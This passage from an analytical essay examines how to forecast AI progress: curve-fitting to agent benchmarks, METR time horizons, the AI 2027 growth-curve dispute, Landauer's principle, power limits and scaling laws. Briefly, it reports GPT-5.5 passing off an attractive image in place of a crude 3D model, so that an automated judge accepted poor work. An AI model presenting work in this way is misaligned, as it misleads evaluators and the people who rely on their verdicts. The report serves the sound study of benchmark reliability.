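The same results can be described as failures. The share of projects that the best agent fails fell from 97.5% to 58.7%. If that share keeps falling by the same proportion each month, its monthly rate of decline is ln(97.5 / 58.7) / 13 = 0.039, and it reaches 10% after ln(58.7 / 10) / 0.039, or about 45 months. This puts the 90% score in August 2030, whereas an exponential in successes puts it in early 2027. The predicted date depends on how the results are described, so anyone who uses one of these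 curves needs a reason for counting successes, failures or odds.

Some redescriptions only appear to differ from the original. Mazeika and colleagues also rate agents on the Elo scale, familiar from chess, where a lead of 400 points means odds of 10 to 1. A steady rise in Elo relative to the human baseline is a steady rise in the logarithm of the odds. A straight line through these ratings is therefore equivalent to the logistic curve and can't count as independent support.

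Two data points can't test any of these curves, because each curve has two adjustable numbers and was fitted to pass through both points. A good test is one that a false hypothesis would probably fail. Norton's example is testing whether a dead lamp has a bad bulb by replacing the bulb, since the lamp would very likely stay dark if something else were wrong. A score from between the two dates is a weak test of this kind. The Center for AI Safety's *A Significant Increase in Digital Labor Automation* gives 15.8% for Claude Fable 5, while Import AI (2026) reported the result in July 2026 as 16.1%.

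| Curve | What stays constant | Wait for 90% after November 2026 | Implied score in July 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Exponential in successes | Proportional growth of the score | 4 months | 17% |
| Logistic | Proportional growth of the odds | 10 months | 20% |
| Straight line | Points gained | 16 months | 29% |
| Exponential in failures | Proportional fall in failures | 45 months | 31% |

The July score counts heavily against the last two curves and slightly favours the exponential in successes over the logistic. But the exponential would pass 100% in just over four months, so it must fail before then. The forecast also depends on the starting point. If the forecaster uses only the July and November scores, the exponential gives about 3 months, while the logistic curve and the straight line both give about 8.

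Before relying on such comparisons, a forecaster should repeat the first step and check whether the scores measure the same thing. In July, the Center for AI Safety changed the set-up as well as the models. Agents had up to 24 hours per project and a second AI that criticised drafts until they were good enough or the money ran out. The budget was $50 per project for most models and $150 for Fable 5, which costs more to use. Some of the rise may come from larger budgets and better tools. Budgets could keep growing and tools could keep improving, but the forecaster would need a separate reason to expect them to keep pace with the models.

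The choice of judges could distort the series even more. The Center built an automated judge and calibrated it on earlier models, whose work human evaluators had accepted 3.3% of the time. The automated judge accepted 17.9% of GPT-5.5's work, while human evaluators accepted 6.25%. In one project, GPT-5.5 used an image generator to make an attractive picture of a bathroom, but the 3D model that the picture was supposed to show was crude and misshapen. Switching from human to automated judges partway through the series would produce a jump in the acceptance rate that didn't reflect better work.

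### What would favour each curve

The missing fact is mostly about how the projects' difficulty is distributed. Suppose models gain ability at a steady rate on some scale of difficulty. If the 240 projects are spread evenly along that scale, models complete about the same number of new ones each month, and the score rises in a straight line. If most projects are of middling difficulty, with a few very easy and a few very hard ones, the score rises slowly, then fast, then slowly again, as on a logistic curve.

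The number of completed projects grows exponentially only if each step up the scale contains more projects than the last, in proportion to the number already completed. That can be true at the easy end of the same bunched distribution, so the early part of a logistic curve looks exponential. Failures would decline by a steady proportion if every unfinished project had the same chance each month of being completed by the next model, as every atom of a radioactive element has the same chance of decaying. Equal chances seem unlikely for projects that range from separating vocals from a music track to designing a building.

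Mazeika and colleagues found that 45.6% of the agents' submissions in 2025 were of poor quality, 35.7% were incomplete and 17.6% contained corrupted files, with some showing several faults. Many failures happened because agents couldn't check their own work, especially when it was visual or interactive. If a single weakness blocks many projects, a model that overcomes it could complete them all, and the score would jump. In the July results, Fable 5 scored nearly twice as much as Claude Opus 4.8, which may be a jump of this kind. Researchers could test this by grouping the failed projects by cause and checking whether models start completing the projects in each group at the same time.

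The logistic calculation also assumes that scores can approach 100%, but evaluators might not accept even a second professional's work as equal to the first's on every project. If the ceiling is 95%, the score takes 12 months to reach 90% instead of 10, and if the ceiling is below 90%, the score never reaches 90%. Evaluators could estimate the ceiling by judging the work of a second set of professionals.

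Without these facts, "between 4 and 16 months" is a list of what three assumptions imply, not a margin of error. The recent fast improvement in models, together with reasons to think that developers will keep improving them, can support the weaker conclusion that the best score will rise further. We can deduce that it won't fall, since a record stands until something beats it.

A score of 90% on the index would also not mean that AI could do 90% of remote work. A conclusion about the labour market would need another inference, with its own warranting fact. The index covers 23 of the 64 categories used by the freelance platform Upwork, and leaves out projects that require talking to the client or working in a team. Mazeika and colleagues warn that an AI with a perfect score might still do worse than people on work the index does not cover. In *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real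 work?*, Hong (2026) gave six models tasks from the research group Epoch AI's own work, and none met the standard the group expects of an employee.

### METR's time horizons

The research organisation METR measures AI progress by the length of the tasks that models can complete. Thomas Kwa and colleagues published its first results in 2025, using 170 software and research tasks. *Review: Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* describes the method. People with relevant skills attempted the tasks, and METR defined each task's length as the geometric mean of the times taken in successful attempts. Twelve language models released between 2019 and 2025 then tried the same tasks with no time limit, and failed only if they submitted a wrong answer.

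For each model, METR fits a curve that relates success to task length:

P(success) = 1 / (1 + (t / h)^β)

Here t is the time people need to complete the task, β measures how sharply success falls as tasks get longer, and h is the model's time horizon. When t equals h, the formula gives one half, so h is the length of task at which the model succeeds half the time. It doesn't measure how long the model works, which may be only minutes on a task that takes a person hours.

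GPT-2, released in 2019, had a horizon of two seconds, and Claude 3.7 Sonnet, released in early 2025, had one of 50 minutes, a doubling about every seven months. Extending the trend, METR expected models to reach a horizon of one month between 2027 and 2031. Claude Opus 4.6, released in early 2026, had a horizon of around 12 hours. A month of full-time work is about 167 hours, just under four doublings more. At seven months per doubling, models would reach a one-month horizon in the spring of 2028. But the horizon grew from 50 minutes to 12 hours in only about a year, doubling every three months, and at that pace the date would be early 2027.

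METR has listed reasons for caution. Its tasks are tidier than most jobs, because a computer can score the answers, mistakes are rarely penalized and the work doesn't involve other people. The people it timed often knew less about the software than the regular maintainers, who would have finished sooner. Kwa and colleagues also found that the length of task at which a model succeeds 80% of the time was about five times shorter than its usual horizon. Using the 80% measure leaves the growth rate much the same but makes the predicted date about 16 months later, since a fivefold difference is 2.3 doublings at the original pace. METR called its measurement of Opus 4.6 very noisy, because the model could already do nearly all the tasks.

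The fitted curve has its own warranting fact, which is that tasks that take people longer are harder for AI. The Center for AI Safety accepts this for coding but found it false for the Remote Labor Index, where models were no less successful on tasks that took professionals longer. Models could produce in minutes some digital art that would take a person hours, but they failed at transcribing music, which a skilled musician does quickly.

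A forecaster who ignored this limit would have greatly overestimated Opus 4.6's score on the index. Half the projects in the index took professionals less than 11.5 hours, and Opus 4.6 had a horizon of about 12 hours, so the time-horizon formula implies a score of roughly 50%. It scored 4.17%. Differences in set-up and judging could explain some of the gap, but hardly all of it. METR's trend may be a good guide to the kind of software tasks it measures, but a forecast about "month-long work" in general needs a fact that also covers other kinds of work.

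### The dispute over the curve in *AI 2027*

*AI 2027*, a scenario that the AI Futures Project published in April 2025, describes AI systems taking over AI research within a few years. Eli Lifland and Nikola Jurkovic wrote the accompanying forecast of when AI would match the best programmers at AI companies. One of their methods extended METR's series, allowing for either exponential growth, in which every doubling takes the same amount of time, or faster growth, in which each doubling takes 10% less time than the last.

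The faster curve behaves very differently from an exponential. If the next doubling takes T months, the total time for all future doublings is

T × (1 + 0.9 + 0.9² + …) = T / (1 − 0.9) = 10T

So the horizon becomes infinite after 10T months, which is less than four years when T is 4.5. In June 2025, titotal published a critique of the forecast, objecting that this happens almost regardless of the starting horizon. On the same curve, a model that could manage only tasks lasting a fraction of a second would have an infinite horizon on the same date. titotal also argued that the curve fitted METR's past data poorly and that the forecasters had given little reason for choosing it.

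How well such a curve fits depends heavily on T. With T at 4.5 months, a curve run backwards from Claude 3.7 Sonnet's 50 minutes reaches GPT-2's two seconds more than seven and a half years earlier, but the actual gap was six years. With T at 3.5 months, the curve matches the actual gap, and run forwards it reaches 12 hours in just under 12 months, about when Opus 4.6 appeared. An exponential with a seven-month doubling time would have taken 27 months to go from 50 minutes to 12 hours.

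The newer result counts against the original exponential, but it doesn't establish the faster curve. An exponential that switched to a shorter doubling time around 2024 also fits the three points. Developers released the first "thinking" models late that year, and a change in how they train models could have raised the pace once rather than continually. METR also revised its set of tasks between the measurements, which makes the comparison less exact.

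Lifland and Jurkovic argued for the faster curve on the grounds that someone who can carry out a one-month project may need few new abilities to carry out a two-month one, whereas going from one day to two might take more. Defenders of the curve add that an AI able to do everything people can do would succeed at tasks of any length, so its horizon would be infinite, which an exponential never reaches. If such an AI will exist, this second argument shows that the curve must bend upward at some point, but it gives no reason to think that the bend has begun or that each doubling takes 10% less time.

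Those who prefer the exponential can point to steady growth in training compute and to scaling laws that relate compute to a model's loss. They would still have to connect loss to the length of task a model can do. People who expect acceleration can argue that AI speeds up the research that improves AI, but they need to say how large the effect is.

The claim about skills is easier to check. If long tasks require few abilities that shorter ones don't, a model that succeeds at week-long tasks should do almost as well at two-week tasks, and its success rate should fall more slowly with length among long tasks than among short ones. METR could look for this pattern, but it would need many more tasks that take people weeks.

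## Using physical facts to say what is possible

Physics limits how far some quantities can improve, and a curve fitted to benchmark scores does not show where those limits are. A forecaster who knows the least energy an operation can use, or the highest speed a signal can reach, can reject any prediction that requires less energy or a faster signal. Forecasters can seldom use such a limit to predict when an advance will happen, because developers may approach the limit quickly, slowly or never.

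### The brain as an existence proof

The human brain runs on about 20 watts, roughly the power of a bright LED bulb. People do all their intellectual work with it, so physics permits a system that does this work on 20 watts. This inference carries hardly any inductive risk, since whatever exists is possible. It assumes only that the brain is a physical system, which someone who believes in a non-physical mind would deny. Likewise, the brains of a thousand researchers use about 20 kilowatts in total, so physics doesn't require a power station's output for the work of a large research institute.

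It doesn't follow that digital hardware can match the brain using little energy. That conclusion would require a further fact, perhaps that the brain's abilities depend only on how it processes signals, and that chips can reproduce this processing without using too much energy. Existing AI shows that chips can do some of the same work, but the amount of energy they use is very different. A brain uses about 5,300 kilowatt-hours in thirty years, which a 100-megawatt data centre uses in just over three minutes. The comparison is a little unfair because it leaves out the evolution that shaped the brain before any learning began.

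It also doesn't follow that anyone will build such a system soon. Birds proved that heavy animals could fly, but people watched them for thousands of years before anyone built an aeroplane. The Wright brothers needed a light engine and a way to steer for their 1903 flight, and nobody could have learned from watching birds when those would be available.

The human brain also doesn't set an upper limit on ability. Its size is limited by the skull and the birth canal, and its fastest nerve fibres carry signals at around 100 metres a second, far slower than wires do. These limits don't apply to chips, so they give no reason to think that progress must stop at the human level. How much more capable a larger or faster system would be depends on facts about learning and computation that we can't infer from the brain's existence.

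### Landauer's principle

Physicists have also proposed a lower limit on the energy of computing. In 1961 Rolf Landauer, a physicist at IBM, argued that erasing information necessarily produces heat. To erase a bit is to reset a memory to a standard state, say 0, whatever it held before. According to Landauer's principle, this releases at least

kT ln 2

of heat, where T is the temperature in kelvin and k is Boltzmann's constant, 1.38 × 10⁻²³ joules per kelvin. At 300 kelvin, about room temperature, the minimum is 2.9 × 10⁻²¹ joules.

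The usual illustration is a box that contains a single molecule and has a partition across the middle. A molecule on the left stands for 0 and one on the right for 1. To erase the bit, an operator removes the partition, letting the molecule move through the whole box, and then slowly pushes it into the left half with a piston. One molecule in a volume V exerts an average pressure of kT/V. The work needed to halve the volume is therefore kT ln 2, which passes into the surroundings as heat.

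A 20-watt device uses 20 joules a second. At 300 kelvin it could therefore erase at most 20 / (2.9 × 10⁻²¹), or about 7 × 10²¹, bits a second. Cooling the device on earth doesn't raise this limit. At 3 kelvin each erasure releases a hundredth of the heat, but a perfect refrigerator would need 99 times that heat in work to pump it out into a 300-kelvin room, so the total energy per erasure is unchanged. A device in deep space could shed its heat at about 3 kelvin, so its limit would be a hundred times higher.

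Present chips use far more energy than Landauer's minimum for erasing one bit. Nvidia's H100, released in 2022, does about 10¹⁵ sixteen-bit operations a second on 700 watts, which is 7 × 10⁻¹³ joules per operation, or about 240 million times the minimum. This comparison exaggerates the room for improvement, because one multiplication switches thousands of transistors and the chip also has to fetch the numbers from memory. Jordan and Manikandan (2019), in *Some Like It Hot*, put silicon devices at about a thousand times the minimum. If energy efficiency doubled every two years, these devices would take about twenty years to reach it, so Landauer's principle rules out hardly any forecasts about the next decade.

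The principle is also limited to operations that lose information. An AND gate loses information because three different pairs of inputs give an output of 0, while a NOT gate loses none because its output determines its input. Engineers who work on *reversible computing* hope to build whole computers from operations that lose no information, and so avoid Landauer's minimum.

### A warranting fact in dispute

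Most physicists treat Landauer's principle as settled. *Heat production and error probability relation in Landauer reset at effective temperature* (2016) says there is "no doubt nowadays" about it. Norton is one of its most persistent critics.

Norton (2011), in *Waiting for Landauer*, argues that the usual proofs of Landauer's principle fail. When the operator removes the partition, the molecule spreads irreversibly through the box, and this step creates the entropy that the proof attributes to erasure itself. (The second law of thermodynamics says that total entropy never falls; heat Q released at temperature T adds Q/T to it.) The proof therefore shows only that this method of erasing creates entropy. Other proofs treat a memory whose content nobody knows as if its molecule were moving between both halves of the box. But the molecule stays in one half until the erasure begins, or the box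 would be useless as a memory.

This is close to Norton's objection to bare analogy. The formula for thermodynamic entropy has the same form as Claude Shannon's measure of information, but Norton argues in *Claims that information is fundamental are mistaken* that a shared formula is no reason to think the two quantities are connected.

Defenders answer that an erasure procedure has to work whichever side the molecule is on. Someone could look into the box and slide the molecule across only when it is on the right, but what they saw is then recorded in another memory, which also needs erasing. In *Landauer Defended*, Ladyman and Robertson (2013) stand by an earlier proof according to which a device that beat the bound could reliably turn heat into work, contrary to the second law. Norton thinks the proof's own idealised processes would already break that law. Ladyman and Robertson say he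 gets this result only by adding a process the proof doesn't allow.

*Information and thermodynamics* (Bérut, Petrosyan and Ciliberto, 2015) reports an experiment that trapped a microscopic particle between two wells, one for each value of a bit. The experimenters erased the bit by driving the particle into a chosen well and measured the heat released. As they slowed the cycle, the average heat levelled off at kT ln 2, the minimum for erasing a bit under Landauer's principle. *Experimental verification of Landauer's principle in erasure of nanomagnetic memory bits* (Hong and colleagues, 2014) reports a test on tiny magnets, which are closer to a practical memory, and the result was also compatible with this bound. According to *Going Round in Circles* (Ladyman and Robertson, 2014), Norton objects that the procedure in the particle experiment includes an unnecessary wasteful step and that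 the measurement leaves out the heat from the rest of the apparatus.

The experiments show that a familiar procedure can come close to the bound, at least if we count only the heat around the memory. The claim that no procedure can go lower generalises from the procedures people have tried to all procedures. Ladyman and Robertson suggest that the principle is a reasonable inductive hypothesis if every scheme anyone can think of obeys it. On the material theory, a list of schemes isn't enough, just as a list of wax samples wasn't, and the warrant has to come from a fact about erasure.

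The best candidate is a theorem. Myrvold (2020), in *Shakin’ All Over*, derives a bound from statistical mechanics without assuming that perfectly reversible processes exist. Myrvold (2024), in *A Simple Derivation of the Landauer Bound*, agrees with Norton that the literature is "a bit of a mess" and gives a shorter proof. Suppose one procedure resets both 0 and 1 to the same state, dissipating D₀ on average in the first case and D₁ in the second. Then

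e^(−D₀/kT) + e^(−D₁/kT) ≤ 1

A designer can make D₀ as small as they like, but only by letting D₁ grow. If the two are equal, each is at least kT ln 2 according to the formula.

Norton has since partly changed his position. In *The Simply Uninformed Thermodynamics of Erasure* (2025), he accepts a minimum of k ln 2 of entropy for erasing the one-molecule memory, provided that the same procedure works for both possible contents and leaves no trace of them in the surroundings. But he holds that no real device can reach this minimum, because of an objection he had developed separately.

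That objection concerns *fluctuations*, the random jitter of small systems. A piston light enough for one molecule to hold up would itself be flung about through the whole box. Norton (2013), in *The End of the Thermodynamics of Computation*, argues that any molecular process kept close to balance, as the most efficient processes have to be, is as likely to run backwards as forwards. The odds that it has finished rather than slipped back to the start are

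P(finished) / P(start) = e^(ΔS/k)

where ΔS is the entropy it creates. Creating only k ln 2 gives odds of 2 to 1. Odds of 20 to 1 take about 3k, more than four times as much, and 25k gives about 70 billion to 1. If every bit operation is a separate step, the ceiling for a 20-watt device at 300 kelvin falls from 7 × 10²¹ a second to 1.6 × 10²¹ at the lower odds and 1.9 × 10²⁰ at the higher, and even then more than two billion steps would fail every second.

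Ladyman and Robertson object that something drives a computer forward, so it doesn't wait for fluctuations to do so. Jordan and Manikandan likewise point to the outside work that compresses the molecule. Norton replies in the same exchange that the electric field doing the compressing, and the circuit behind it, are thermal systems with fluctuations of their own. Myrvold and Norton (2023), in *On Norton’s “…Shook…” and Myrvold’s “Shakin’…”*, agree that their results differ because Myrvold leaves the driving systems out of the calculation and Norton includes them, so both can be right. A forecaster should probably include them too, because whoever runs a data centre pays for the whole apparatus.

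For ordinary erasure, Norton's objections would either lower the ceiling of 7 × 10²¹ or leave it unchanged, so it still holds as an upper limit. But they could reduce the room left for improvement. A device a thousand times above Landauer's bound uses about 690kT per bit, which is only 28 times Norton's 25kT. If efficiency doubled every two years, such a device would reach Norton's figure in about ten years, compared with twenty for Landauer's bound.

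Predictions that future AI will compute using almost no energy depend much more heavily on this dispute. *Physical Foundations of Landauer's Principle* (Frank 2019) defends reversible computing and cites an experiment in which moving charge through a resistor, without erasing known information, dissipated much less than kT ln 2. Norton's question about the rest of the apparatus applies to this experiment too. *Too Good to Be True* (Norton 2026) maintains that the energy needed to suppress fluctuations depends on the number of steps and the odds of completing them, whatever logic they carry out. If so, reversible operations need this energy too, although a designer could still save energy by using fewer steps.

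### Power, chips and the speed of signals

Developers will run short of electricity long before their chips reach either bound. A training run of C operations that lasts t seconds, on chips that use e joules per operation, needs an average power of

P = C × e / t

Epoch AI's *Can AI scaling continue through 2030* (2024) examines whether training compute can keep growing about fourfold a year, faster than mobile phone use or solar capacity grew at their peaks. It considers four possible constraints: power, chip manufacturing, data, and delays in moving data during training. It concludes that training runs of 2 × 10²⁹ operations will probably be feasible by 2030. The Decoder's *AI scaling could increase by a factor of 10,000 by 2030*, whose title refers to growth relative to GPT-4, lists power and chip production as the biggest obstacles.

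A forecaster can turn a limit on power into a limit on compute only by also stating the chips' efficiency and the length of the run. On H100s running at full speed, 2 × 10²⁹ operations would use 1.4 × 10¹⁷ joules. Doing them in 100 days would take 23 million chips and 16 gigawatts, the output of about sixteen large nuclear reactors. Chips that used a tenth of the energy per operation would need 1.6 gigawatts, and a run three times as long would need a third of the power. The actual power needed would be higher in each case, because chips spend much of their time waiting for data and also need cooling.

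Delays in moving data impose a different kind of limit, because no amount of money can make a signal travel faster than light. During training, thousands of chips each work on part of a calculation, exchange results, adjust the model and start again. Each step depends on the one before. Suppose a model has 100 layers, and the chips exchange results twice for each layer, once on the way forward through the model and once on the way back. If each exchange takes 10 microseconds, a step takes at least 100 × 2 × 10 microseconds, or 2 milliseconds. A million steps then take at least 33 minutes, however many chips the developer adds. Developers can take fewer steps by putting more examples into each one, but whether the model learns as well that way depends on facts about training, not physics.

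| Limit | Distance from present systems | Prediction it excludes |
|---|---|---|
| Landauer's bound | Silicon about 1,000 times above it in 2019 | A 20-watt device at 300 kelvin erases more than 7 × 10²¹ bits a second |
| Norton's no-go result, at 25k a step | About 28 times, for the same silicon | Reliable molecular computing costs almost nothing per step |
| Power | One gigawatt for 100 days gives H100s at most 1.2 × 10²⁸ operations | The same site completes a run of 2 × 10²⁹ in that time without chips at least 16 times as efficient |
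| Signal delay, in the example above | Large runs take weeks or months, against a minimum of 33 minutes | Adding chips cuts the run to a few minutes |

Forecasters can't work out from these limits alone when anyone will reach them. They also need a rate of growth, which depends on what developers choose to build and can pay for. If the largest training runs have grown fourfold a year since GPT-4 appeared in March 2023 and continue to do so, they will reach 10,000 times its compute in late 2029. But a November 2026 entry on Epoch AI's *AI scaling* page puts the past year's growth in compute capacity at 2.6 times. The largest runs can grow faster than total capacity only by taking a larger share of it, which can't continue indefinitely. If their growth slowed to 2.6 times a year from now on, they would reach the same size in early 2031, and the physical limits allow either date.

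Known durations, such as the length of clinical trials, are the main exception because they can rule out dates that are too early. Epoch AI's *AI in 2030* points out that the drugs that regulators will approve by 2030 are already in development. So under present rules, a new drug that AI invents in 2028 is unlikely to be on sale by 2030, however good the AI is.

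## Using facts about learning and computation to project abilities

A forecaster can work out from physical limits how much compute a developer could use, but not what a model trained with it could do. Predicting abilities from compute requires facts about learning. Some of these are theorems, and others are regularities that engineers have measured and only partly explained.

### The no-free-lunch theorems

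Suppose someone gets a bowl of oatmeal every morning and tries to predict whether it will be tasty, using only what happened on earlier mornings. *The No-Free-Lunch Theorems of Supervised Learning* (Sterkenburg and Grünwald, 2021) uses this example to introduce a family of results from the 1990s. Over three mornings there are eight possible histories. Any method of prediction makes no mistakes in one of them, one mistake in three of them, two mistakes in another three, and three mistakes in the remaining one. If all eight histories are equally likely, every method is wrong half the time on average.

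Suppose a function assigns one of k labels to each of n cases, and a learner has seen m of the labels. Then kⁿ⁻ᵐ functions agree with everything the learner has seen. For any unseen case, exactly kⁿ⁻ᵐ⁻¹ of them assign each possible label, so the data alone favour none. Ebtekar, Hutter and Sutherland (2026), in *Understanding Generalization Requires Universal Induction*, give an example with 19 cases and 19 labels, where the learner has seen that 4 goes to 4, 8 to 8 and 11 to 11. Most people would guess that 0 goes to 0, but the formula x + (x − 4)(x − 8)(x − 11), taking the remainder after division by 19, fits the data equally well and sends 0 to 9. They also prove that if every sequence of problems counts equally, the problems already solved give no information about the next one.

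David Wolpert, who proved the original theorems, concluded that all learning algorithms are equivalent on average. Sterkenburg and Grünwald object that this conclusion depends on giving every possible situation the same weight, which amounts to assuming that learning is impossible. They think a weaker claim holds without the weights, namely that any method that works from data alone does badly in some situation where another method does well. In *Absolutely No Free Lunches!*, Belot (2020) proves results of this kind for infinite sequences of 0s and 1s. If success means predicting every digit correctly from some point on, any method succeeds on a set of sequences that could be numbered 1, 2, 3 and so on, and fails on a set too large to number this way.

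This is a mathematical form of an argument familiar to followers of Norton, that every pattern of inductive inference fails in some possible world. Sterkenburg and Grünwald draw a similar conclusion about the many standard algorithms that need two inputs, the data and a set of candidate rules. They call this set a *model*, which here doesn't mean a trained model like those behind chatbots. The set represents what the user assumes about the domain, and the algorithm is justified only relative to that assumption.

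The simplest such algorithm picks the candidate that makes the fewest mistakes on the training examples. If there are M candidates, and the n examples are independent draws from the same source as future cases, the expected error rate exceeds that of the best candidate by at most

√(ln M / 2n)

With a million candidates and 10,000 examples, that is 2.6 percentage points. An algorithm that picked the candidate with the *most* mistakes would approach the worst candidate just as reliably, so learning theory does give a reason to prefer the algorithm that picks the candidate with the fewest. But the guarantee is of little use if all million candidates are bad, and whether one of them is good depends on the subject. Unlike Norton, Sterkenburg and Grünwald keep general rules of induction, as long as the rules take local assumptions as an input. This difference matters little to a forecaster, who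 has to find support for the assumptions either way.

### Can an AI be general?

The theorems came up in a public argument in December 2025. The AI researcher Yann LeCun said general intelligence does not exist, since even human intelligence is highly specialised. According to The Decoder's *Yann LeCun calls general intelligence "complete BS"*, Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind granted that any finite system must specialise to some degree in what it is learning. But he distinguished general intelligence from universal intelligence, and said a general system could in principle learn anything computable, given enough time, memory and data.

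The theorems rule out a learner that does well in every logically possible situation. They apply to brains too, so they don't show that AI will fall short of people. People still learn physics, cookery and chess, so the situations they meet must have some structure that suits human learning. The theorems give no reason why a machine couldn't exploit the same structure, but they don't show that one will. To infer that an AI will learn to run a company because it learned to write, program and recognise images, we need a fact about what running a company has in common with those tasks.

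Wilson (2025) proposes in *Deep Learning is Not So Mysterious or Different* that neural networks and naturally occurring data both lean towards low Kolmogorov complexity, which is the length of the shortest program that produces the data. This fact would be broad enough to cover most tasks. Networks designed for images have a bias that also suits tabular data, as we would expect if the proposal is right. But *Do We Always Need the Simplicity Bias?* (2025) identifies tasks on which the usual networks' bias towards simple functions is not the best one.

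Sterkenburg, Herrmann and Romeijn (2026), in *Benign interpolation and Occam's razor*, find a gap in explanations of this type. Learning theorists have proved that choosing from a small enough *set* of candidate rules protects a learner from being misled by the training data. Today's networks choose from enormous sets and fit their training data perfectly, without the poor performance on new data that older theory predicts. Newer explanations say that training picks out *individual* rules that are simple. Sterkenburg and colleagues know of no theorem that connects an individual rule's simplicity with success on new data, and they argue that appeals to simplicity rest on an unstated, substantive assumption about the world.

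Ebtekar and colleagues think there is still a universal answer. They favour programs that are short given all the information a learner already has, and prove that another method can predict better than their ideal one only to the extent that it contains extra information about the data. No computer can run the ideal method, though they see evidence that leading AI systems roughly approximate it. Even if they are right, a forecaster would still have to find out whether running a company has a short description given the information the system already has, and how much data the system would need to find it.

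### The form of a scaling law

For one quantity, loss, engineers have measured how learning improves with scale. Hoffmann and colleagues (2022), in *Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models*, fitted this formula:

L = E + A/N^α + B/D^β

- L is the loss on new text. A language model gives a probability to each possible next token (a word or part of a word), and the loss is the average of −ln p, where p is the probability it gave to the token that actually came next.
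- N is the number of parameters, the adjustable numbers inside the model.
- D is the number of tokens in the training data.
- E is the loss that would remain with unlimited parameters and data, because nobody can predict text perfectly.
- A and α determine how much loss comes from the model's limited size, and how fast it shrinks as N grows.
- B and β do the same for the limited amount of data.

All five constants come from fitting the formula to finished training runs. In *Chinchilla Scaling*, Besiroglu, Erdil and colleagues (2024) reconstructed 240 of the original data points from a published graph and found that the original constants fitted them badly. The software that Hoffmann and colleagues used had stopped searching too early. The corrected constants are E = 1.8172, A = 482.01, α = 0.3478, B = 2,085.43 and β = 0.3658.

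Training takes about 6ND operations. Hoffmann and colleagues' own model, Chinchilla, had 70 billion parameters and 1.4 trillion training tokens, so it took about 5.9 × 10²³. The corrected formula gives it a loss of

1.8172 + 0.0815 + 0.0752 = 1.974

Now take the run of 2 × 10²⁹ operations that Epoch AI expects to be feasible by 2030. If the developer keeps Chinchilla's ratio of 20 tokens per parameter, then 6 × N × 20N = 2 × 10²⁹, so N is 4.1 × 10¹³ and D is 8.2 × 10¹⁴. The projected loss is

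1.8172 + 0.0089 + 0.0073 = 1.833

With 340,000 times the compute, loss falls by 0.14, which means the geometric mean of the probability given to the correct token rises from about 14% to 16%. The formula doesn't show whether this numerically small change amounts to slightly better spelling or a new ability to do research.

The projection is also less certain than its decimals suggest.

| | Corrected constants | Original constants |
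|---|---|---|
| Loss of Chinchilla | 1.97 | 1.92 |
| Loss of a run of 2 × 10²⁹ operations | 1.83 | 1.73 |
| Lowest possible loss (E) | 1.82 | 1.69 |

The two sets of constants come from fitting the same formula to mostly the same experiments, yet the losses they project at 2 × 10²⁹ operations differ by 0.11, nearly as much as the improvement that the corrected formula projects. The projected loss is 0.016 above E, and the standard error of E alone is about twice that, at 0.03. The original experiments used models of 70 million to just over 16 billion parameters and at most 500 billion tokens. A run at the top of both ranges would take about 5 × 10²² operations, and the projection is for a run that takes about four million times as many.

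### How far the laws have held

In 2020 Jared Kaplan and colleagues at OpenAI reported that loss falls as a power law in model size, data and compute, with some trends holding over more than seven orders of magnitude. They advised developers to spend extra compute mostly on larger models. Developers followed the advice, training GPT-3 and Google's Gopher on only one or two tokens per parameter. Two years later Hoffmann and colleagues found that model size and data should grow at the same rate. Their model Chinchilla, a quarter the size of Gopher, outperformed it using the same training compute.

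*Agentic Large Language Models* (2026), a survey, explains that the disagreement arose because Kaplan and colleagues had extrapolated from the early part of training runs, which made large models trained briefly look better than they were. Their curves fitted this early data well, but developers applied them to finished runs.

The later advice has lasted better, although it too depends on small differences between constants. *Evaluating the Robustness of Chinchilla Compute-Optimal Scaling* (2025) derives the best ratio of data to parameters, which changes with compute C as C^((α−β)/(α+β)) and so stays constant if the exponents α and β are equal. Over the 340,000-fold increase in compute, the ratio falls by about a quarter under the corrected fit, where α and β are nearly equal, but triples under the original constants.

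To test a law as a forecasting tool, a researcher has to fit it to small runs and use it to predict large runs left out of the fit. Li and Maddison (2026), in *Predicting Large Model Test Losses with a Noisy Quadratic System*, did this with Hoffmann and colleagues' data. The formula fitted well when they used all the runs. When they fitted it only to low-compute runs, leaving a 50-fold gap in compute between those and the runs to be predicted, its predictions for the largest runs were noticeably worse. OpenAI had more success in 2023, when it reported predicting GPT-4's final loss from models trained with at most a ten-thousandth of the compute. But OpenAI was predicting only one model and could train the smaller ones in the same way, whereas a forecaster looking ahead to 2030 doesn't know how developers will train their models then.

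Laws of the same form also hold for models that Hoffmann and colleagues didn't study, such as diffusion language models, which fill in many tokens at once instead of writing from left to right. *Training Optimal Large Diffusion Language Models* (2025) finds similar exponents for them, but recommends 2.2 to 6.7 times as much training data as Hoffmann and colleagues did. Someone projecting from the earlier work would have been right to carry over the form of the law, but would have wasted compute by also carrying over the ratio of training data to model size.

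Much recent progress comes from reinforcement learning, in which a model attempts tasks and training strengthens whatever earned a good score. *The Art of Scaling Reinforcement Learning Compute for LLMs* (Khatri et al., October 2025) reports experiments that used more than 400,000 hours of processor time. Success rates followed an S-shaped curve that levelled off below 100%. In the largest run, a curve fitted to the first 50,000 hours correctly predicted the results of the next 50,000. The test problems were new but of the same kind as the training problems, and different training recipes could level off at different success rates. The curve therefore supports predictions about doubling the compute with the same recipe and the same kind of problem, but gives little support to predictions about how well next year's recipe will work for other tasks, such as legal work.

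### Why loss falls as a power law

A forecaster who knew why these laws hold could say when they will stop holding. *Neural Scaling Universality* (Liu and Gore, 2026) describes the mainstream view that power laws in loss come from power laws in data. Suppose that predicting text requires many separate skills, and that the kth most important skill matters in proportion to 1/k^(1+s). If a model learns the most important skills first and has learned n of them, the loss from the remaining skills is the sum of the later terms, which is roughly proportional to 1/nˢ. If the number of skills a model can hold grows in proportion to its number of parameters, N, loss falls as 1/Nˢ.

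In *Deriving neural scaling laws from the statistics of natural language*, Cagnetta, Raventós and colleagues (2026) calculate a scaling exponent before looking at any scaling curve. They start from the fact that a word gives some information about words much later in the text, though less as the distance grows.

1. The correlation between tokens n places apart falls as 1/nᶜ.
2. A sample of D tokens contains random noise of about 1/√D, so a model can detect a correlation only if it is larger than that. The longest useful distance therefore grows as D^(1/2c).
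3. The uncertainty that remains about the next token, once a model uses the previous n, falls towards its limit as 1/nᵘ.
4. Putting the two together, loss falls towards its limit as 1/D^(u/2c).

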